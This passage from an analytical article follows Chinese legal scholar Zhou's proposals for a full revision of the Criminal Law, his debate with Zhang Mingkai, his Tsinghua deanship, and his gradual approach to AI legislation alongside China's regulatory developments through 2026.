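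Other decisions come very late. On 24 August 2015, five days before the final vote on the same amendment, the Standing Committee received a proposal to keep the most corrupt officials in prison for life, without further sentence reductions or parole, after their suspended death sentences were commuted. The proposal became law. Outsiders had almost no chance in those five days to follow who had argued for what.

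In its reports, the Constitution and Law Committee gives reasons for changes but does not name the people who suggested them. Its December 2023 report on a revision of the State Council Organic Law, which governs China's cabinet, is one example. After the usual consultation, the committee reviewed the draft article by article on 5 December, with officials from the State Council's general office and the Ministry of Justice present, and met again on 18 December.

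One article of the draft listed the principles that the State Council must follow. According to the report, some Standing Committee members, central departments, scholars and members of the public proposed mentioning administration according to law, and the committee recommended adding it. Another article tied the State Council's powers to a single article of the constitution. Some Standing Committee members and central departments pointed out that other constitutional provisions and statutes also give it powers, and the committee recommended wording that covers them all.

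A reader can trace each of these changes from the objection to the new wording, but cannot identify who proposed any of them. Zhou's suggestions are especially hard to identify because he fits several of the report's categories. The report could attribute a suggestion of his to Standing Committee members or to scholars, or present it as the committee's own recommendation.

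## Deanship, a new criminal code and AI law since 2020

Zhou has published proposals for the Criminal Law under his own name, while the committee's reports do not name the people behind a change. In November 2020 Xi Jinping told a Communist Party conference that China should use its experience of making the Civil Code to codify other fields of law when they were ready. Zhou's 2021 article *法典化时代的刑法典修订*, in the journal *中国法学*, sets out what codification would mean for criminal law.

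### Revising the whole code

Zhou thinks the 1979 and 1997 criminal laws were already codes in substance, because each organized the rules on crime into a system. Adding the word "code" (典) to the title would therefore achieve little by itself. But the 1997 drafters worked somewhat hastily, while the market economy was young and society was changing quickly. Zhou wants the legislature to revise the entire law so that its parts are consistent with each other and with the rest of Chinese law.

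A less ambitious option would be to keep passing amendments and periodically merge them into the text. Zhou cites Gao Mingxuan, who helped revive the four-element theory in 1982, for the view that amendments keep the law stable while letting it adapt. Zhou would accept this approach if the present law were basically sound, but he thinks it has too many defects. By December 2020 the legislature had changed 138 articles, added 53 and deleted one. He counts 505 articles, including one outside the code, and 483 offences.

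Some of these changes caused new inconsistencies. For example, illegal mining had been an offence only if the miner ignored an order to stop. The Eighth Amendment removed that condition, so the offence no longer matched the Mineral Resources Law.

The same amendment made it a crime to refuse to pay wages and placed the offence among the property crimes. Critics objected that the state was using criminal law to collect private debts. Zhou replies that an employer is guilty only after ignoring an official order to pay. He thinks the offence mainly protects the authority of that order, so it could move to the chapter on social order. This is hard to reconcile with his statement, later in the article, that criminal law does not protect administrative order for its own sake. The two positions are consistent only if the order to pay deserves protection because workers need their wages, which is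 a reason to keep the offence among the property crimes.

Zhou would also fill gaps in the general part with rules on omissions, mistakes about the law, and the difference between serious and minor crimes. He would add grounds that justify an act, such as the victim's consent or the use of force to catch an offender. Legal scholars already accept such grounds, but Zhou argues that Chinese judges rarely dare to acquit without a written rule. These additions would give courts more written rules to apply at the last step of his theory of crime, where they check for exceptions.

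One of his proposed rules concerns people who unintentionally cause a death. If a creditor locks up a debtor who then kills himself in despair over the debt, most courts convict the creditor of unlawful detention causing death. Zhou notes that most offences of this type carry a minimum sentence of ten years in prison. He would require that the death result from a danger inherent in the original crime, which would exclude a suicide over debt.

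He also criticizes vague wording. More than a third of the articles in the specific part depend on phrases such as "serious circumstances" or "serious consequences". In 2015, one of these phrases narrowed the petitioning offence in Article 290. It protects some petitioners but leaves the authorities to decide how much disruption is serious.

### Zhang Mingkai's objection

Zhou would keep all ordinary offences in one code, while Zhang Mingkai would divide them among the code, separate criminal statutes and the administrative laws that govern particular fields. At present, an administrative law might ban the sale of a dangerous product while the Criminal Law sets the punishment. Zhang objects that this splits a single rule in two and makes it harder to apply. He also objects on constitutional grounds that many articles of the code leave the content of an offence to administrative rules, so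 government agencies end up deciding what is criminal when only the legislature should.

Zhou answers that an administrative law would split the rule as well, since it usually puts its bans in one chapter and its penalties in another. Courts would still have to separate crimes from minor violations, whichever law contained the offence. On the constitutional point, he argues that even if the Narcotics Control Law defined all drug crimes, for example, it would still need a list of banned substances, which an agency would have to update as new drugs appeared.

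The drug example shows that some delegation is unavoidable, but it does not show that the code must delegate as much as it does now. Zhou says that the code leaves too much to administrative rules and asks the legislature to delegate less. He therefore accepts much of Zhang's complaint but rejects the remedy.

His better argument for a single code is that it limits the creation of new crimes. Zhou thinks Chinese institutions rely too readily on criminal punishment. If every new administrative law could create crimes, he expects that many would, partly to protect the authority of the agencies involved. China had this arrangement before 1997, and it produced scattered offences with uneven penalties. A single code makes it easier to compare a proposed penalty with existing ones, and helps local judges, whose training varies, find the law.

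Zhou does accept separate statutes for special situations, such as the 1998 decision on foreign-exchange fraud. The legislature had considered amending the criminal code and consulted Wang Hanbin, who had long directed legislative work. Wang preferred a separate decision because the crime belonged to a particular period. The legislature might no longer need the offence once China relaxed its currency controls, and could deal with it more easily if it was outside the code.

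### More offences and lighter penalties

Zhou wants the revised code to contain many more minor offences, including assault, threats, disclosing other people's secrets, sexual harassment and the use of forged documents. He also wants to punish people who fail to save a stranger's life when they could do so easily and without danger.

Opponents say that new offences are often symbolic and that criminal law should be a last resort. Zhou accepts the last-resort principle but thinks they misjudge what courts do when the code has a gap. If someone throws an object from a high building and no minor offence fits, a court may convict him of endangering public safety by dangerous means, a much more serious crime. The defendant would then get a lighter sentence if the code had a specific minor offence.

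This holds only for people the courts would have convicted anyway. A new offence also reaches people who would otherwise have gone free or paid an administrative fine. Zhou concedes that dangerous driving, one of the newer minor offences, seems to have spread too widely, and blames the way officials apply it. But his case for new offences assumes that courts struggle to resist pressure to convict, and the same courts would apply the new offences.

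His main safeguard is the idea of legal interest. He requires an offence to protect something real that matters to individuals, even when it formally protects a collective good such as public safety. He uses this test to remove crimes as well as add them. For instance, he doubts that group sex among adults harms others enough to justify a criminal ban.

The test also applies to crimes committed with computers and data. Zhou points out that German law has separate offences for damaging objects, data and computers, whereas China has far fewer. His most detailed example is interference with a business through information networks, such as when a trader uses software to flood a rival's online shop with false orders until it has to stop selling. According to Zhou, courts mostly treat such cases as the crime of sabotaging production and business, which covers destroying machinery, maiming draught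 animals or using "other methods".

Zhou argues that "other methods" must resemble the two examples before it. Cutting off a factory's power or ruining a farmer's seedlings would qualify, but false orders do not damage equipment or livestock. Convicting the trader of this crime therefore stretches the law, and Zhou wants a new offence of obstructing business (妨害业务罪) to cover what the trader did. A broad definition could also catch people who organize an online boycott, so the law would have to specify which means are forbidden.

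Zhou wants to combine more offences with lighter punishment. Many of the new crimes would carry at most one year in prison. He would limit the death penalty to crimes that cause death, and lower the age above which courts generally cannot impose it, currently 75. He would also reduce the consequences that follow a conviction for a minor crime such as dangerous driving.

He lists existing penalties that are inconsistent with one another. Kidnapping carries a higher minimum sentence than intentional homicide, and buying protected wild animals can bring a heavier sentence than buying an abducted woman or child. Two other items on the list give him reasons both for and against the Twelfth Amendment of 2023. He thought the penalties for giving and taking bribes were out of balance, and the amendment aligned their ranges of imprisonment. But he also doubted that penalties for private-company staff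 should be raised to treat them like officials, and the amendment extended three offences to private companies.

Zhou advised the legislature to begin research soon but take its time drafting. He warned it against giving in to public demands for harsher punishment, which news coverage of crime can intensify. The Twelfth Amendment continued the piecemeal approach that he wanted to replace with a full revision.

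### Dean of the law school

Zhou became dean of Tsinghua's law school in July 2022. The titles and summaries in the Dean's Column show a strong interest in the rule of law and the constitution. He called his address to new students that September "捍卫法治 始终如一" (Defending the Rule of Law, Always). On 4 January 2023 the magazine *China Newsweek* named him its rule-of-law figure of 2022.

In an interview two months later, he described constitutional review as a way to let the constitution protect every person. In China, the legislature is responsible for this review, which checks whether laws and other rules conform to the constitution. Zhou was looking forward to the revision of the Legislation Law, which his committee was then examining.

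His term as dean ended in June 2025, and he remained a professor at the school.

### No hurry for an AI law

Zhou made his best-known statement on artificial intelligence at a forum in Beijing in the last months of his deanship. He said the legislature recognized that AI needed regulation but saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law, according to the regulatory news service MLex in *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (1 April 2025). He also indicated that he was reluctant to draw on the risk-based approach of the European Union's AI Act.

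That approach sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, as the law firm Guantao explains in a guide to the Act. The Act bans systems whose risk it considers unacceptable and places no extra limits on those with the lowest risk. Systems in between must meet requirements such as those on data quality, transparency, security and record-keeping, and developers have to prove more if their systems could do more harm.

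Chinese scholars disagree about this model. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法* (AI Legislation), would borrow from it but adjust the controls to the setting where people use a system. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (Rebuilding the Purpose of AI Legislation around Trust), reports the objection that strict tiers make innovation harder for small companies. A commentary from Fudan University reports that the EU proposed in 2025 to relax some of its own limits on using data to train models, and warns that a hasty AI law may fail to keep pace with the technology.

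Zhou's 2021 article suggests why he favors a comprehensive criminal code but is cautious about AI legislation. He thought criminal law was ready for a full revision partly because markets had matured and social relations in the relevant fields changed less often. He also wrote that rapid advances in science and technology make it impossible to settle the rules of any field permanently. By these standards, AI in 2025 was a poor candidate for a comprehensive law.

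Many others wanted to move faster. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work toward an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). By 2024, most scholars in the field favoured faster legislation but disagreed about its content, according to the editor of *人工智能法* (The AI Law), a forum by Yang Jianjun and colleagues. Some had already written complete drafts. One, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, and in most cases lets developers train models on copyrighted works.

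Cao (2025), in *Guardrails needed for AI growth*, reported that some of Zhou's fellow deputies also called for greater regulation at the NPC's session in March 2025. According to Legal Daily, the third version of a model AI law was released on 29 March, three days before the MLex report, at a forum hosted by a research association of the China Law Society.

Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice-president of the China University of Political Science and Law, renewed the argument on 24 December 2025 in a Legal Daily article. He called for advancing legislation to promote the "healthy development" of AI, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). In October the Party's Central Committee had also recommended better AI laws and regulations as part of the next five-year plan, as Cao (2026) notes in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. Zhou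 had not opposed an AI law in principle, so he and Shi differ mainly on timing.

When to pass a general AI law depends on whether separate rules can regulate AI adequately until then. In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defended a gradual approach close to Zhou's. He argued that AI raises different problems in different industries, so rules for each field can be more precise, while a general law written too early might contain only vague principles. He said lawmakers should first understand how the technology develops, how businesses use it and how well the existing rules work.

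Wang takes the opposite view, arguing that rules scattered across many laws leave some conduct unregulated and regulate other conduct twice because they lack a common purpose. For example, if a hospital's AI system harms a patient, the developer, the supplier and the hospital may each blame the others. A rule for hospitals could settle that case, but a similar dispute over a bank's system would need another rule. A general law could set the basic division of liability for both.

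### What China has enacted

So far China has followed the gradual approach. In October 2025 the NPC Standing Committee took up a draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. Its AI clauses, described in China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025), supported research, algorithms and infrastructure and provided for better ethical rules and closer monitoring of security risks. They have since become law, and Zhi cites them as a legal basis for keeping AI reliable and under control. Government departments have also issued rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and synthetic media.

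On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the Standing Committee published their legislative plans for the year. The State Council wanted to "accelerate" comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee directed the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting, but planned a debate only if circumstances allowed. This left the legislature room to wait, much as Zhou had described a year earlier. On 31 July the state planning agency also promised to speed up the AI law, according to the headline of a report by the technology site IT之家.

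Lawmakers meanwhile continued to legislate field by field. In August the Standing Committee began reviewing a road safety bill with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. The chapter covers the conditions for driving on public roads, traffic violations and insurance, according to Xinhua's *China reviews road safety law amendment with new autonomous driving rules* (2026).

Provinces and cities have gone further. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed regulations to promote AI in 2022, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an October report in the state news magazine 瞭望, describes new local drafts. Jiangsu province's draft would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as health care and finance when the people affected ask. Hangzhou's draft would target employers who use AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs.

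Several of these drafts also grade AI by risk. They follow Shenzhen and Shanghai, which require advance assessment of high-risk uses but rely more on disclosure and later checks for the rest. This broadly resembles the European approach, so Chinese law includes risk levels despite Zhou's reluctance to copy the EU. The lawyers and local officials 瞭望 interviewed still wanted national legislation on issues such as liability and citizens' rights.

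China had no comprehensive AI law in mid-October 2026, and the Standing Committee did not pass one at the session that ended on 6 November. It did ratify an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).
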